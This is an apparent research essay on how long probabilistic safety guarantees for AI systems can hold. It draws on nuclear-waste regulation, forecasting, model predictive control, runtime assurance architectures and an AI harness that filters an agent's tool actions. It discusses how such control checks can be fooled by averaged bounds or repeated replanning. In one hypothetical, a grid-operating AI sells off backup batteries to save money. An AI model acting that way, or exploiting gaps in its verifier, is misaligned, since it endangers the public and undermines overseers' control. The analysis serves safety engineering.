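The 10,000-year period came from the EPA's general standard for such waste, first issued in 1985, which aimed to keep additional deaths worldwide below 1,000 over that time. In 1992 Congress ordered a separate standard for Yucca Mountain, based on advice from the National Academy of Sciences. The National Research Council's resulting report, *Technical Bases for Yucca Mountain Standards* (1995), found no scientific basis for stopping at 10,000 years. The waste packages would fail slowly, so the greatest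 risk might come tens or hundreds of thousands of years after the repository closed. The report recommended assessing the risk at its peak, and described this as feasible for as long as the local geology stays stable, about a million years.

The EPA kept the 10,000-year period in its 2001 standard anyway. It required calculations up to the peak dose but set no limit on doses after that period. According to EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008), the overriding reason was the growing uncertainty of the projections. Nevada and an environmental group sued, and in July 2004 a federal appeals court struck down the 10,000-year period because the law required the EPA to follow the academy's findings. The court did not find that anyone can predict doses a million years ahead.

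EPA's 2008 rule for Yucca Mountain allows a radiation dose of 15 millirem per year for the first 10,000 years and 100 millirem per year after that, up to one million years. The Congressional Research Service report *EPA’s Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain* calls the rule the first federal attempt to regulate public health so far ahead. Both limits were still in the federal regulations in August 2026.

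The limit for Yucca Mountain after 10,000 years is much looser than it may look. It allows the site alone to expose a person to 100 millirem per year. According to the National Research Council, international bodies recommend that amount as the maximum from all man-made sources together, apart from medicine, and countries typically reserve 10 to 30 millirem of it for waste. The EPA argued that, given the uncertainty, a limit of 15 millirem over a million years would not be a reasonable test of the store. A verifier facing the same uncertainty would have to raise its bound but not the limit, so it would probably reject the design.

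The EPA became stricter in another respect. Its 2005 draft would have compared the median simulated dose with the limit for the later period. The final rule uses the mean, which rare high doses raise much more. For example, if 99 simulations out of 100 give 10 millirem and one gives 10,000, the store would pass on the median of 10 millirem but fail on the mean of about 110.

### What the million-year figure leaves out

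For the million-year projection, the regulation in eCFR's *Public Health and Environmental Standards for Disposal* requires the Department of Energy to assume that society, human biology, knowledge and technology stay as they were when it applied for a licence. The department must vary the geology, water flow and climate, but may represent the climate after 10,000 years with constant conditions. The dose is calculated for a hypothetical person who lives above the most contaminated groundwater, eats like today's residents of a nearby town and drinks two litres of that groundwater a day.

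The analysis also ignores any event with a probability below one in 100 million per year. Over 10,000 years, such an event has at most a one-in-10,000 chance of happening. The 2008 rule kept this threshold but extended the period to a million years, so the analysis can now leave out events with up to a 1% chance of happening in that time. The combined probability of several such events could be higher.

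The result is that the average projected dose stays below the limit if people go on living as they do now and nothing very unlikely happens. This result is useful for comparing designs and shows whether the rock and the waste packages work as intended. The regulation requires only a "reasonable expectation" of compliance, since absolute proof is impossible. The EPA also notes that other countries and international agencies give numerical projections less weight the further ahead they reach.

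### Why regulators prescribe a drilling accident

The assumption of an unchanging society cannot settle whether somebody will one day drill into the waste by mistake. The probability of harm from drilling has two factors:

P(harm from drilling) = P(someone drills into the waste) × P(harm, given that someone does)

Engineers can estimate the consequences of drilling into the waste from the properties of the waste, the rock and the groundwater. How often people will drill depends on who lives in Nevada in 50,000 years, what they are looking for and whether they can read our warning signs. The National Research Council concluded that nobody can assess that frequency for the far future, and recommended calculating only the consequences.

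The regulation therefore prescribes the accident. In it, people looking for water use today's techniques to drill one hole through a decayed waste package into the groundwater below, and they do not seal it carefully afterwards. The Department of Energy must work out the earliest time at which drillers could do this without noticing the package. It must then show that the resulting dose stays within the usual limits.

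If the store passes, the probability of this accident doesn't matter, because the dose would be acceptable even if the accident were certain. But the guarantee covers only the accident described, which is a plausible mistake rather than the worst case. Ten boreholes might release more than one would, and mining the mountain could do far more damage.

### Weeks for epidemics, years for politics

Epidemiologists cannot assume that human behaviour will stay the same, because it affects how fast a disease spreads. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected predictions from more than 90 research groups. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) found that a third of the 27 models with a long enough record did no better than a naive baseline. A combination of many models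 gave the most consistently accurate forecasts. Errors twenty weeks ahead were three to five times as large as those one week ahead.

A small mistake about behaviour can produce errors of this kind. Suppose each patient infects 1.2 other people on average, forecasters assume 1.3, and each round of infection takes five days. Their forecast of new cases is 12% too high after one week, 57% too high after four weeks, and more than nine times the true number after twenty. Real epidemics rarely grow unchecked for that long, partly because people stay at home when many others fall ill. That response limits growth but makes the turning points hard to predict.

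Political forecasts can reach further if they concern things that rarely change. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) chose such questions for *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. In 1988 and 1997, specialists and generalists estimated the probability that countries would acquire nuclear weapons or that borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years. The specialists were more accurate about nuclear weapons but not about borders. Accuracy also fell faster over time on the questions where expertise gave no short-term advantage.

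These results give some support for long-range forecasts, but far less than a harm bound requires. A forecaster who says that a border has a 5% chance of changing may be well calibrated over many borders. But checking a claim of one in ten thousand would take tens of thousands of comparable cases, and there are not that many in world politics.

More detailed models of people may not extend the horizon much. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews evidence of chaos in single neurons, small networks of neurons and traffic, but the evidence for whole brains is mixed. It concludes that some brain activity can become unpredictable in under a second, however well one knows the brain's state, but that much human behaviour remains predictable even long in advance. A verifier could probably predict that most people will sleep at night, but not what a particular attacker will do next week.

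### People as a set of possible behaviours

The set of possible behaviours that Dalrymple and colleagues want the verifier to check avoids the forecasting problem altogether. They point out that an accurate model of people would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. If B is the set, with no probabilities attached to its members, the verifier has to show that

P(harm by time T, given behaviour b) ≤ p for every b in B

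Each b is a complete way of behaving, which may include reactions to what the AI does and some randomness. The rest of the world model can keep its probabilities, so the verifier might combine precise models of turbines and sensors with a very loose model of customers.

Dalrymple, commenting online as davidad, gives another reason for keeping the model vague about people. If an AI's plan is optimised using a detailed model of how human brains respond to language, the plan will probably involve persuading people. Without that detail, the search for a good plan is much less likely to find one that relies on propaganda.

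The bound is sound as long as B contains what people actually do, but it can be very high. Suppose each attempt to hack the hypothetical grid has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and attackers can try once a day. A forecaster who expects one attempt a year would put the risk over thirty years at about 0.3%. A verifier that does not rely on such forecasts has to allow for an attempt every day, which gives a bound of 66.5% over the same period. Over a single day, the bound would be 0.01%.

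Longer periods also add possibilities to the set B. Within an hour, customers can switch appliances on or off. Within thirty years, they can buy electric cars, elect a government that closes power stations, or invent new ways to attack the grid. The method doesn't require anyone to assign probabilities, but whoever writes down B still has to decide which possibilities to include. If the set is too small, the bound may be wrong, and if it is too large, the bound may be vacuous.

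Engineers can sometimes make the bound useful again by changing the system. Suppose the grid can supply 2.5 gigawatts to a million homes. Each home normally uses 2 kilowatts on a winter evening but could draw 10. If B allows every household to switch on everything at once, demand could reach 10 gigawatts, which would certainly cause a blackout, so the bound is one. Now suppose the meters limit each home to 2.4 kilowatts whenever supplies are short. Demand then cannot exceed 2.4 gigawatts, whatever people do, so the verifier no longer needs a model of the customers for this type of blackout. It does need evidence that the meters work and that nobody can hack them.

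### Predictions that change what they predict

People sometimes make a forecast wrong by reacting to it, which can't happen with a forecast of an asteroid's path. If epidemiologists predict a surge, people may avoid crowds and the surge may never come. AI Impacts makes a similar point about financial markets, where a predictable pattern tends to disappear once someone finds it and makes money from it.

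Acting on a harm bound can make it wrong in the same way. Suppose a verifier correctly calculates that the grid's yearly blackout risk is 0.5%. Reassured, the operator sells some of the backup batteries, which raises the risk to 1%. An explicit world model may also help attackers, since it lists the assumptions they would have to break.

Deploying an AI can change people's behaviour even if nobody publishes an estimate of the risk, as when drivers get used to autonomous cars. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that powerful AI will probably create unprecedented situations, so developers should assume that conditions will shift. When conditions shift, records from before the deployment are a poor guide to the years after it.

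Modelling people as a set of behaviours, B, helps here because the verifier doesn't have to predict which reaction will happen. If B includes the sale of the batteries, the bound holds whether or not they are sold. A probability forecast would have to remain correct after everyone has read it. But B can include only reactions that somebody thought of or that a general description happens to cover, and powerful AI makes surprises more likely.

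### Which AI harms can have long bounds?

Long bounds rest on slow quantities, physical limits or prescribed scenarios. Some harms from AI offer at least one of these.

Physical limits are the most promising, since they don't require predicting what the AI will do. An AI that operates a crane cannot lift more than the crane's motor allows. If the grid AI can disconnect at most 50,000 homes, it cannot directly black out 100,000, though it might still do so by setting off a chain of failures. Many apparent limits exist only in software, such as a cap on how much money a trading AI may spend. These last only as long as the software withstands attackers, possibly including the AI itself.

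Quantities that change slowly are harder to find for AI. Factories for advanced chips take years to build, which limits how many AI systems can run at once but not what each can do, because a software update can change that overnight. The thousand-year study of asteroids works partly because no one is changing the asteroids' orbits, but a slow quantity in AI may stop being slow if an intelligent system acts to change it.

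Prescribed scenarios are common in engineering. Grid operators, for example, plan for the sudden loss of any single large component. A regulator could similarly require that the grid survive an hour in which the AI gives the most harmful commands it can. The regulator would then not need to estimate the probability of such behaviour, which is likely to be the hardest number to defend. This requirement would not cover an AI that waits, or one that works through other systems.

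Engineered pathogens are an intermediate case. Proofs about the safeguards on DNA synthesis machines can set a limit of this kind, but a bound on the overall risk also has to cover machines without those safeguards.

Political manipulation and economic disruption seem to lack all three supports. These harms work through millions of people who react quickly to the AI and to each other, and no single scenario represents the rest. Today, a sound bound on their probability over decades would probably be vacuous.

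None of the figures below that reach beyond 25 years depends on forecasting what people will decide.

| Subject | Period | Quantity | What limits it | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impacts (Sentry) | 100 years | Probability of impact | Timing errors, close passes by planets | The search stops |
| Large asteroids (Fuentes-Muñoz and colleagues) | 1,000 years | Distance between orbits | Close passes that scatter the orbits | All positions along the orbit count as equally likely |
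| Waste at Yucca Mountain | 1 million years | Mean yearly dose to a hypothetical resident | Geological change, unpredictable societies | A looser limit after 10,000 years, a fixed society and a prescribed borehole |
| COVID-19 deaths | Up to 20 weeks | Number of deaths | Changes in behaviour | Errors grow three- to fivefold |
| Nuclear proliferation and borders | Up to 25 years | Probability of a change | Rare political decisions | Little is left but the base rate |
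| People affected by a guaranteed safe AI | Any | Highest probability of harm over a set of behaviours | The set grows with time | The bound becomes vacuous |

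## Do many short guarantees add up to a long one?

Predictions for the next day are far more accurate than predictions for the next thirty years, so a developer might verify the AI on the hypothetical grid for one day at a time and renew the guarantee every morning. Together, the daily guarantees cover a long period, but their risks add up. Adding them up is valid only if each guarantee holds regardless of what happened on the days before.

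### The rule for adding up windows

Divide the safety horizon into N windows, and suppose that the probability of harm in each window is at most q after any harmless history. The probability of getting through two windows is the probability of getting through the first, multiplied by the probability of getting through the second given that the first was harmless. Both factors are at least 1 − q. With N windows there are N such factors, so

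P(harm within N windows) ≤ 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ ≤ Nq

The allowance for errors in the world model has the same form. If q comes from a proof about the model, the verifier has to add that allowance to q.

The rule holds even when the windows aren't independent, as long as q is high enough to cover the dangerous stretches. For example, a storm may last a week, so a dangerous Monday makes a dangerous Tuesday more likely. In that case, q has to be high enough for a Tuesday in the middle of a storm.

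Multiplying the chances of no harm at each step underestimated the risk in the logistic map only because the 6.4% chance of harm used for each step does not take the history into account. If the last step was harmless, the chance of harm on the next one is 6.8%.

### Short windows need very small limits

A daily limit of one in ten thousand allows a 3.6% risk of a blackout over a year and about 67% over thirty years. To keep the risk for a whole year within one in ten thousand, the operator can allow only about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per day, or one in 3.65 million. If the same limit has to cover all thirty years, the allowance is smaller still:

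| Length of window | Windows in thirty years | Risk allowed per window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 30 | 1 in 300,000 |
| 1 day | 11,000 | 1 in 110 million |
| 1 hour | 263,000 | 1 in 2.6 billion |
| 5 seconds | 189 million | 1 in 1.9 trillion |

If the danger is the same at all times, a shorter window also contains less of it, so the AI doesn't have to be safer. But the proof gets harder, because some of its errors don't shrink with the window. Suppose each verification has a one-in-100-million chance of missing an imminent blackout because a sensor misread the state of the grid. Over 30 years, yearly verifications add almost nothing to the total risk, but daily ones add 0.011%, which is already over the limit, and hourly ones add 0.26%. Below some length, shortening the window adds more risk from these fixed errors than it removes through better predictions.

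Daily limits don't reduce the amount of simulation either. Checking the yearly limit of one in ten thousand takes about 30,000 simulated years without a blackout. Checking the matching daily limit takes about 11 million simulated days without one, which is also about 30,000 years. Each daily run needs a model that is accurate for only one day, but the verifier has to repeat all 11 million runs every morning because the grid starts each day in a different state.

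### A limit that holds only on average

The rule can fail badly if q is an average over starting states. Suppose the grid's blackout risk depends on how full its batteries are in the morning, and the developer has records from years of human operation:

| Batteries in the morning | Share of past days | Blackout risk that day |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 90% | 0.001% |
| Half full | 9% | 0.01% |
| Empty | 1% | 0.8% |

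The average risk is 0.0098% per day, just within a daily limit of 0.01%. The AI then takes over with full batteries. To save money, it sells half their capacity each day and never recharges them. From the third morning on, the batteries are empty and the risk is 0.8% every day. A verifier that applies the old average approves every window. Under the rule, the risk over a year would be at most 3.6%, but it is actually 95%.

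Averaging over this AI's own histories would reveal the problem, since the average on the third day is 0.8%. But as with model error, the developer has no records of those histories before deployment.

Bacci and Parker calculate the probability of failure within k steps separately for each starting state, using the probabilities of failure within k − 1 steps from the states that could come next. They then take the highest result over all the starting states they want to cover, rather than the average. For batteries that start full, the same calculation gives a risk of 0.001% over one day, 0.011% over two and 0.81% over three. A verifier that looked three days ahead would therefore reject the AI on the first morning. One that looked only one day ahead would have to assume a risk of 0.8% in every window or prove that the batteries never run empty.

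### Guarantees without an end date

If the bound for each window is the same positive q, the bound on total risk approaches one as the number of windows grows, as it does with a constant hazard rate. Harm may still never happen, since the true risk could be lower than q, but the guarantee no longer rules out near-certain harm. A guarantee for an unlimited period needs window risks q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on whose sum is within the limit on total risk.

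One way to keep the total risk under a fixed limit is to halve the allowance each day. If the limit is 0.01%, the AI may take a risk of 0.005% on the first day, 0.0025% on the second and 0.00125% on the third. The total never exceeds 0.01%, however many days follow. But by day 30 the allowance is about one in 11 trillion, and a computer fault that corrupts the verification is probably more likely than that.

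The allowance can fall more slowly and still have a finite sum. An allowance proportional to 1/k² on day k can start at 0.006% and is still about one in two trillion after thirty years. An allowance of 0.01% divided by k has an infinite sum, so it gives no guarantee for an unlimited period, but its total is only 0.1% after thirty years and 0.2% after a million years. For a finite safety horizon, the total up to the end date matters, and it makes little difference whether the sum would stay finite forever.

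The risks will fall only if something reduces them. Engineers may find and fix faults in the AI, so the risk from those faults could shrink over time. But storms don't become rarer once the grid has survived a few, and attackers may well improve.

Some control engineers get a finite sum by giving later risks less weight. In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints*, Yan, Goulart and Cannon (2018) limit a discounted sum of the probabilities of breaking a safety rule. This lets them guarantee that the controller can always meet the limit, even if disturbances can be arbitrarily large. But the discounted sum can be much smaller than the probability of harm. If each day counts 1% less than the day before, a constant daily risk of 0.01% gives a discounted sum of only 1% over all time, although harm eventually becomes almost certain.

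### Planning again at every step

Control engineers have studied renewed guarantees for years, because many of their controllers make a new plan at every step. In *model predictive control*, a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first, measures the result and plans again. When disturbances are random, engineers often add a *chance constraint*, which limits the probability that the system leaves a set of safe states.

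Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, explain why such a constraint at every moment says little about a whole mission. Suppose a car has a 1% probability of being in a collision at each of 100 moments. If exactly one collision happens on every trip, at a random moment, the car meets the 1% limit each time and still crashes on every trip. To make a mission of N steps succeed with probability S in this way, the probability of being safe at each step must be at least

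1 − (1 − S)/N

Building a 99% safety guarantee over 1,000 steps from per-step guarantees requires each step to be 99.999% safe. Wang and Gros object that on long missions this requirement becomes almost absolute, and that it is stricter than necessary when dangerous moments tend to cluster.

The shortest guarantee covers only the next instant. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety*, note that this is enough when disturbances are small and have a known maximum, because a system that is sure to stay safe from each instant to the next stays safe throughout. If disturbances have no maximum, every instant carries a small risk, and these risks can accumulate until long-term safety is unlikely. Looking further ahead takes more computation, and the resulting delay can make the system less safe.

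*Iterative Risk Allocation* (Ono and Williams, 2008) limits the probability of breaking any constraint over the whole planning period, then divides this total into shares chosen to improve performance. For example, a grid with a yearly limit of one in ten thousand could reserve 90% of it for twenty stormy days. Each stormy day could then have a risk of 4.5 in a million, about 16 times an equal daily share. Another approach assigns failure a penalty, which the planner balances against other objectives. Tech Briefs, describing work by Ono and Yoshiaki Kuwata for NASA, notes that an arbitrary penalty cannot explicitly bound the probability that a mission fails.

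Even a limit on each whole plan may not keep the risk low over the whole mission if the controller keeps replanning. Suppose the grid AI plans 24 hours ahead with a total blackout risk of at most 0.01%, carries out the first hour and plans again. The cheapest plan may be to run without reserves for the first hour, which uses up the whole 0.01%, and to take no risk for the other 23. If the same is true each time it replans, the AI runs every hour without reserves, even though every plan meets the limit. Over a year, the blackout risk reaches 58%, compared with 3.6% if the AI had carried out each 24-hour plan to the end.

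The AI in this example carries out one hour of each plan, so its window under the rule about windows is one hour. An operator who counts 365 daily guarantees would be using the wrong window length.

### When no acceptable plan is left

The rule also assumes that the AI can meet the limit in every window, and sometimes it can't. On the third morning of the battery example, a verifier that checks the batteries would find a risk of 0.8%. If no available action can bring the risk below 0.01%, the verifier has to reject every plan, even though the grid has to keep running.

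Engineers call a controller *recursively feasible* if having an acceptable plan now ensures that it will have one at every later step. According to *Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems with Unbounded Additive Uncertainties* (2021), this is typically impossible to guarantee when disturbances can be arbitrarily large, because a rare one may leave no acceptable plan. A simple remedy is to start each new plan from the state the old plan predicted, so that an acceptable plan always exists. But the controller then ignores its latest measurement, which can make it perform worse. An improved version uses the measurement whenever that leaves an acceptable plan and falls back on the prediction otherwise. This fallback is a weakness for a harm bound, because the controller ignores the measurement exactly when something unusual has happened.

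Ono (2012) sets a weaker requirement in *Joint chance-constrained model predictive control with probabilistic resolvability*. If his controller has an acceptable plan now, there must be at least a stated probability that it will also find acceptable plans at later steps. The controller also limits the probability of breaking any constraint over a finite planning period.

The chance of getting stuck then becomes part of the total risk. Suppose each day has a risk q of harm and a further risk r of getting stuck, meaning that no acceptable plan exists the next morning. If the verifier counts getting stuck as harm, its bound for N days is N(q + r). With a daily r of 0.1%, the chance of getting stuck within a year can reach 31%, so r must be about as small as q unless a backup controller can take over. Wang and Gros consider Ono's approach insufficient because it gives no meaningful guarantee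 for the whole mission.

### One budget for the whole mission

Wang and Gros start from the observation that a mission's chance of success changes as it proceeds. A mission that begins with a 98% chance may, after one step, have a 99% chance in half of all cases and 97% in the other half. A controller that insisted on 98% from every state might find no plan in the unlucky half. But the average is still 98%, and Wang and Gros prove that this holds throughout a mission as long as the controller keeps to its original plan. (Missions that have already failed count as zero.) Their method allows the controller to replan without losing this average:

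1. Make a plan for the whole mission with a probability of success of at least S₀.
2. Carry out the first action and measure the new state.
3. Simulate the rest of the old plan from this state to estimate its probability of success.
4. Choose a new plan whose probability of success is at least γ times that estimate, where γ is at most one. Then return to step 2.

The controller never gets stuck, because the old plan always passes the test in step 4. After N − 1 rounds of replanning, the whole mission's probability of success is at least S₀ × γᴺ⁻¹.

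This also prevents the AI from repeatedly postponing its careful hours. If the old plan takes no risk for the next 23 hours, its probability of success over those hours is 100%. With γ equal to one, the new plan has to match that, so the AI can't take the same risk again.

Wang and Gros tested the method on a simple simulated system with two variables and a mission of 11 steps. They set S₀ to 98% and γ to 0.99, which guarantees a success rate of at least 88.6%. In 100,000 simulated missions, 99.88% succeeded. They attribute the difference to the controller's cautious planning, which required each plan to work in all of a large set of randomly drawn scenarios.

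With a limit of one in ten thousand, the method has the same precision problem as short windows. Suppose the grid operator replans daily for a year and allows half the limit for the first plan and half for all later changes. Each change may then lower the probability of success by at most about one in seven million. To estimate the old plan's risk that precisely, the verifier would need about 2.7 billion simulated runs every day. The result would still be an estimate, so the overall guarantee would not be a sound bound.

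Each plan also has to reach the end of the mission. Wang and Gros leave to future work the use of shorter planning periods that move forward with time. For the grid, the first plan would need a harm bound for all thirty years, which is what the developer hoped to avoid by using windows. Mission-wide constraints prevent the AI from using the same risk allowance more than once, but the developer still needs a long prediction.

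Other methods have similar restrictions. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) shows how to find the optimal policy that keeps the risk over a whole trajectory of finite length within a limit. *Stochastic MPC with Online-optimized Policies and Closed-loop Guarantees* (2025) presents a controller that always has an acceptable plan and meets its chance constraints as it replans. Its guarantee applies to linear systems with normally distributed disturbances, but a power grid in a storm is not linear and its disturbances are not normally distributed.

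### The same limit for AI agents

*AI Harness* (Zhong and Zhu, 2026) applies the rule to AI agents that use software tools. The harness is a program between the AI model and its tools. The model proposes an action, such as changing a record or running code, and the harness can accept, rewrite, delay or stop it.

Zhong and Zhu prove that a suitable harness can keep the system within its safe states forever, provided that certain assumptions hold. For example, the model must make only the kinds of proposals that the designers allowed for, and the sensors must work as described. While the assumptions hold, the risk in every window is zero, and any number of windows adds up to zero. The remaining risk is that an assumption fails. If the probability of this at step t is at most εₜ after any history, then

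P(the system leaves its safe states within H steps) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_H

Zhong and Zhu point out that adding the bounds doesn't require independence, that a sum above one is vacuous, and that a constant positive ε gives no guarantee for an unlimited period. AI agents can quickly reach a sum above one because they take so many steps. If an agent uses its tools 10,000 times a day, keeping the yearly bound on failure to one in ten thousand allows a failure probability of only one in 37 billion per use.

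In Zhong and Zhu's tests with a real AI model, all proposals stayed within the assumed range in 428 of 450 episodes. In those 428, the full harness allowed no violations and the agent completed every task. If the other 22 episodes reflected the true rate of failed assumptions, the bound would exceed one after 21 episodes. A proposal outside the assumed range doesn't necessarily cause harm, but the proof no longer rules harm out. Zhong and Zhu warn against taking ε from a single finite experiment, and even 450 episodes without a failure would exclude only failure rates above about 0.7% per episode.

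A harness can also keep every window safe by preventing the agent from getting anything done. When Zhong and Zhu removed the harness's live information about the systems behind the tools, the harness still allowed no violations in the same 428 episodes, but the agent completed none of its tasks. Waiting is usually harmless for an office assistant, but not for an AI that balances a power grid, because demand keeps changing while it waits.

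The sum covers only failures to which someone can assign a probability. If the designers overlook a type of failure, no εₜ accounts for it. Zhong and Zhu treat such an omission as a fault in the specification. Renewing the guarantee every morning with the same specification repeats the omission in every window.

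## What if the harm comes just after the checked period ends?

A chess program that searches a fixed number of moves ahead can treat a delayed loss as an avoided one. The computer scientist Hans Berliner described this in 1973 and called it the *horizon effect*. Suppose a program looks six half-moves ahead, three for each side, and finds that its opponent will capture its trapped bishop on the sixth. If the program first offers a pawn that the opponent has to take, the bishop's capture moves to the eighth half-move, beyond the search. The program then counts the loss of one pawn instead of a bishop, which is worth about three pawns. Once the pawn has been offered and taken, the bishop is again six half-moves from capture, so the program offers a second pawn, and later a third, and eventually loses all three pawns and the bishop.

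A verifier that checks an AI one window at a time can also overlook harm that comes just after a window ends. Adding up the limits on the probability of harm in each window is still valid, but only if each limit holds after every possible harmless history. If a harmless window can leave the system in a position where harm is certain in the next window, the limit for that next window has to be one.

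### A drone over a lake

Suppose a drone is filming a boat race 60 seconds' flight from the shore. It can't land on water, and its battery will last another 100 seconds. Before every second of flight, a verifier checks whether the drone will stay in the air for the next 30 seconds.

| Time | Flight time left | 30-second check | Can the drone still reach the shore? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 100 s | Passes | Yes |
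| 40 s | 60 s | Passes | Yes, if it leaves at once |
| 41 s | 59 s | Passes | No |
| 70 s | 30 s | Passes | No |
| 71 s | 29 s | Fails | No |

The drone's last chance to turn back is at second 40, and it falls into the lake at second 100. The verifier approves it 30 more times after second 40. Each of these checks is correct, since the drone does stay in the air for the next 30 seconds.

A longer window helps only if the check fails while the drone can still get home. A 61-second check fails in time, at second 40, but a 60-second check first fails at second 41, one second too late. On a larger lake, even 61 seconds would be too short.

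### Ending every plan in a safe state

Chess programmers reduce the horizon effect by extending the search until no major capture is pending, and only then evaluating the position. Model predictive control similarly requires every plan to end in a *safe state*, where the system can remain without causing harm for as long as needed. A *backup controller*, usually a simple one, must be able to bring the system there.

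For the drone, the safe state is on the ground ashore. The verifier approves another second of filming only if the drone could still fly to the shore afterwards. This check only just passes at second 39 and fails at second 40, so the drone flies home on the plan that the verifier approved a second earlier. With a window of only 30 seconds, no plan would reach the shore from so far out, so the verifier would have stopped the drone much closer to land.

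The backup controller doesn't have to be good at the AI's task. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup controller always performs the same manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull upwards.

### A guarantee without an end date

In a design called Simplex, a decision module switches from an unverified controller to a backup controller before the first can cause harm. Engineers have to prove in advance that the backup controller works, which can be difficult for complex systems. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replaced this proof with checks that run while the system operates. Dalrymple cites their design in ARIA's original thesis as a way to verify an AI's actions in real time. With an AI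 as the unverified controller, it repeats five steps:

1. The AI proposes a command.
2. The backup controller adds further commands to make a plan that should end safely.
3. The decision module tests the plan on the world model. The plan passes only if the system stays safe under every disturbance that the model allows, both during the plan and afterwards, with the last command repeated forever.
4. If the plan passes, it replaces the stored plan. If it fails, or the test takes too long, the stored plan remains.
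5. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan and removes it from the plan.

The proof of safety is by induction. At the start, the system needs one plan that would pass the test, such as leaving the drone on the ground. If the stored plan would still pass at some later step, the decision module either keeps it or replaces it with another that passes. The system then carries out the first command of the chosen plan. The rest of that plan is still safe whatever disturbance follows, because the test covered every disturbance. The system therefore has a safe plan at the next step too, and by the same argument at every step after that.

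Each test may simulate less than a minute, but the guarantee holds indefinitely because every plan ends in a condition that the verifier can show to be safe from then on. The guarantee requires only the decision module and the world model to be correct, so it holds even if the AI and the backup controller are both faulty.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16 aircraft that started around a circle and flew straight towards its centre. The backup controller consisted of neural networks meant for encounters between two aircraft. When the networks alone controlled three aircraft, two of them passed within 175 feet of each other. With black-box simplex and a required minimum distance of 1,500 feet, the closest pass was 1,602 feet for three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet for fifteen.

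A decision module that rejected every plan would also satisfy the proof, but the drone would never take off. Mehmood and colleagues therefore compared how much the two systems interfered with the flights. The networks alone kept four aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, while black-box simplex let them pass within 1,600 feet of each other, so they could fly much closer to their intended routes.

"Forever" in step 3 means forever in the world model. Before the first test, the stored plan had the aircraft fly in circles indefinitely. The model tracks each aircraft's position, speed, rotation and thrust, but not its fuel, so circling is safe forever in the model even though a real aircraft would crash after running out of fuel. Mehmood and colleagues describe circling elsewhere as a way to give people time to intervene. A safe state only has to last until someone or something else can take over,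 but the verifier has to know how long that will take.

### When the model is uncertain

*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) uses the same kind of induction in a *predictive safety filter*. A learning algorithm proposes an action, and the filter searches for an N-step plan whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one. The plan must respect all safety limits and end in a set of states where a known controller can keep the system safe. In the simplest version, the plan must also stay in situations that the model describes accurately.

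If the filter finds no such plan, it continues towards the safe set with a plan one step shorter. This shorter plan must exist because the previous plan already led there. After N failures in a row, the system has reached the safe set, and the known controller takes over. The algorithm can therefore explore freely as long as there is still a plan that returns the system to the safe set.

When the model is uncertain, Wabersich and Zeilinger surround the planned path with a tube that has a chosen probability of containing the real path. The tube widens with time, so the filter must keep later parts of the plan further from the limits. They require the real path to stay inside the tube for *all* future times with this probability, which is possible in their setting because the uncertainty is about fixed properties of the system.

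Suppose there is a one-in-10,000 chance that the drone is heavier than the model allows. This risk is the same after one flight as after a thousand, because the drone's weight doesn't change. The risk from gusts, however, grows with flight time. If each second brings a one-in-a-million chance of a gust stronger than the model allows, the chance of meeting one during ten hours of flight is at most 3.6%.

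In Dalrymple's description of black-box simplex, the backup controller need only be "still very likely capable" of recovery after each action. The induction can still give a useful guarantee without an end date if the remaining doubt is about a fixed property, but if every step brings a new risk, the risks add up as they do for separate windows.

The model may also be wrong in ways that nobody has quantified. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from the model can make a safety filter fail. They add a second planning problem, which always has a solution, and use it to steer the system back to states where the original filter works. This could help a drone that the wind has blown slightly off course, but not one with too little charge left to get home.

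### How long must the window be?

The window has to be long enough for the system to reach a safe state. Let V be the time that one verification takes, R the time needed to reach a safe state, W the window and H the predictability horizon. The verifier measures the system at time 0 and approves a plan at time V. If no later plan passes, the system has to follow this one to a safe state, where it arrives at time V + R. Predictions based on the measurement at time 0 must therefore reach at least that far, and they lose their value at H. This gives

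V + R ≤ W ≤ H

If V + R is greater than H, no window satisfies both conditions. Renewing the guarantee more often can't fix this, because each new plan has the same problem.

For the drone, suppose each verification takes one second. In steady wind, the verifier can predict 300 seconds ahead whether the drone will get home, but only 40 seconds ahead in squalls.

| Situation | V + R | H | Possible windows |
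|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds from shore, steady wind | 61 s | 300 s | 61 to 300 s |
| 60 seconds from shore, squalls | 61 s | 40 s | None |
| 30 seconds from shore, squalls | 31 s | 40 s | 31 to 40 s |

The operator can make a window possible by keeping the drone near the shore, stationing a boat it can land on, or grounding it during squalls. These measures all limit where and when the drone can work.

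H is how far ahead the verifier can predict whether the backup plan will succeed, which can be much further than it can predict the outcome of the AI's task. The verifier only has to predict whether the drone can get ashore, not which boat will win the race. This is the main advantage of a backup controller over trying to foresee everything the AI might do.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Just before H, predictions are barely better than the base rate, which is rarely good enough for a limit of one in ten thousand, so the longest useful window is probably well below H. The exception is when dangerous gusts are so rare that their base rate already meets the limit, in which case the verifier doesn't need to forecast them.

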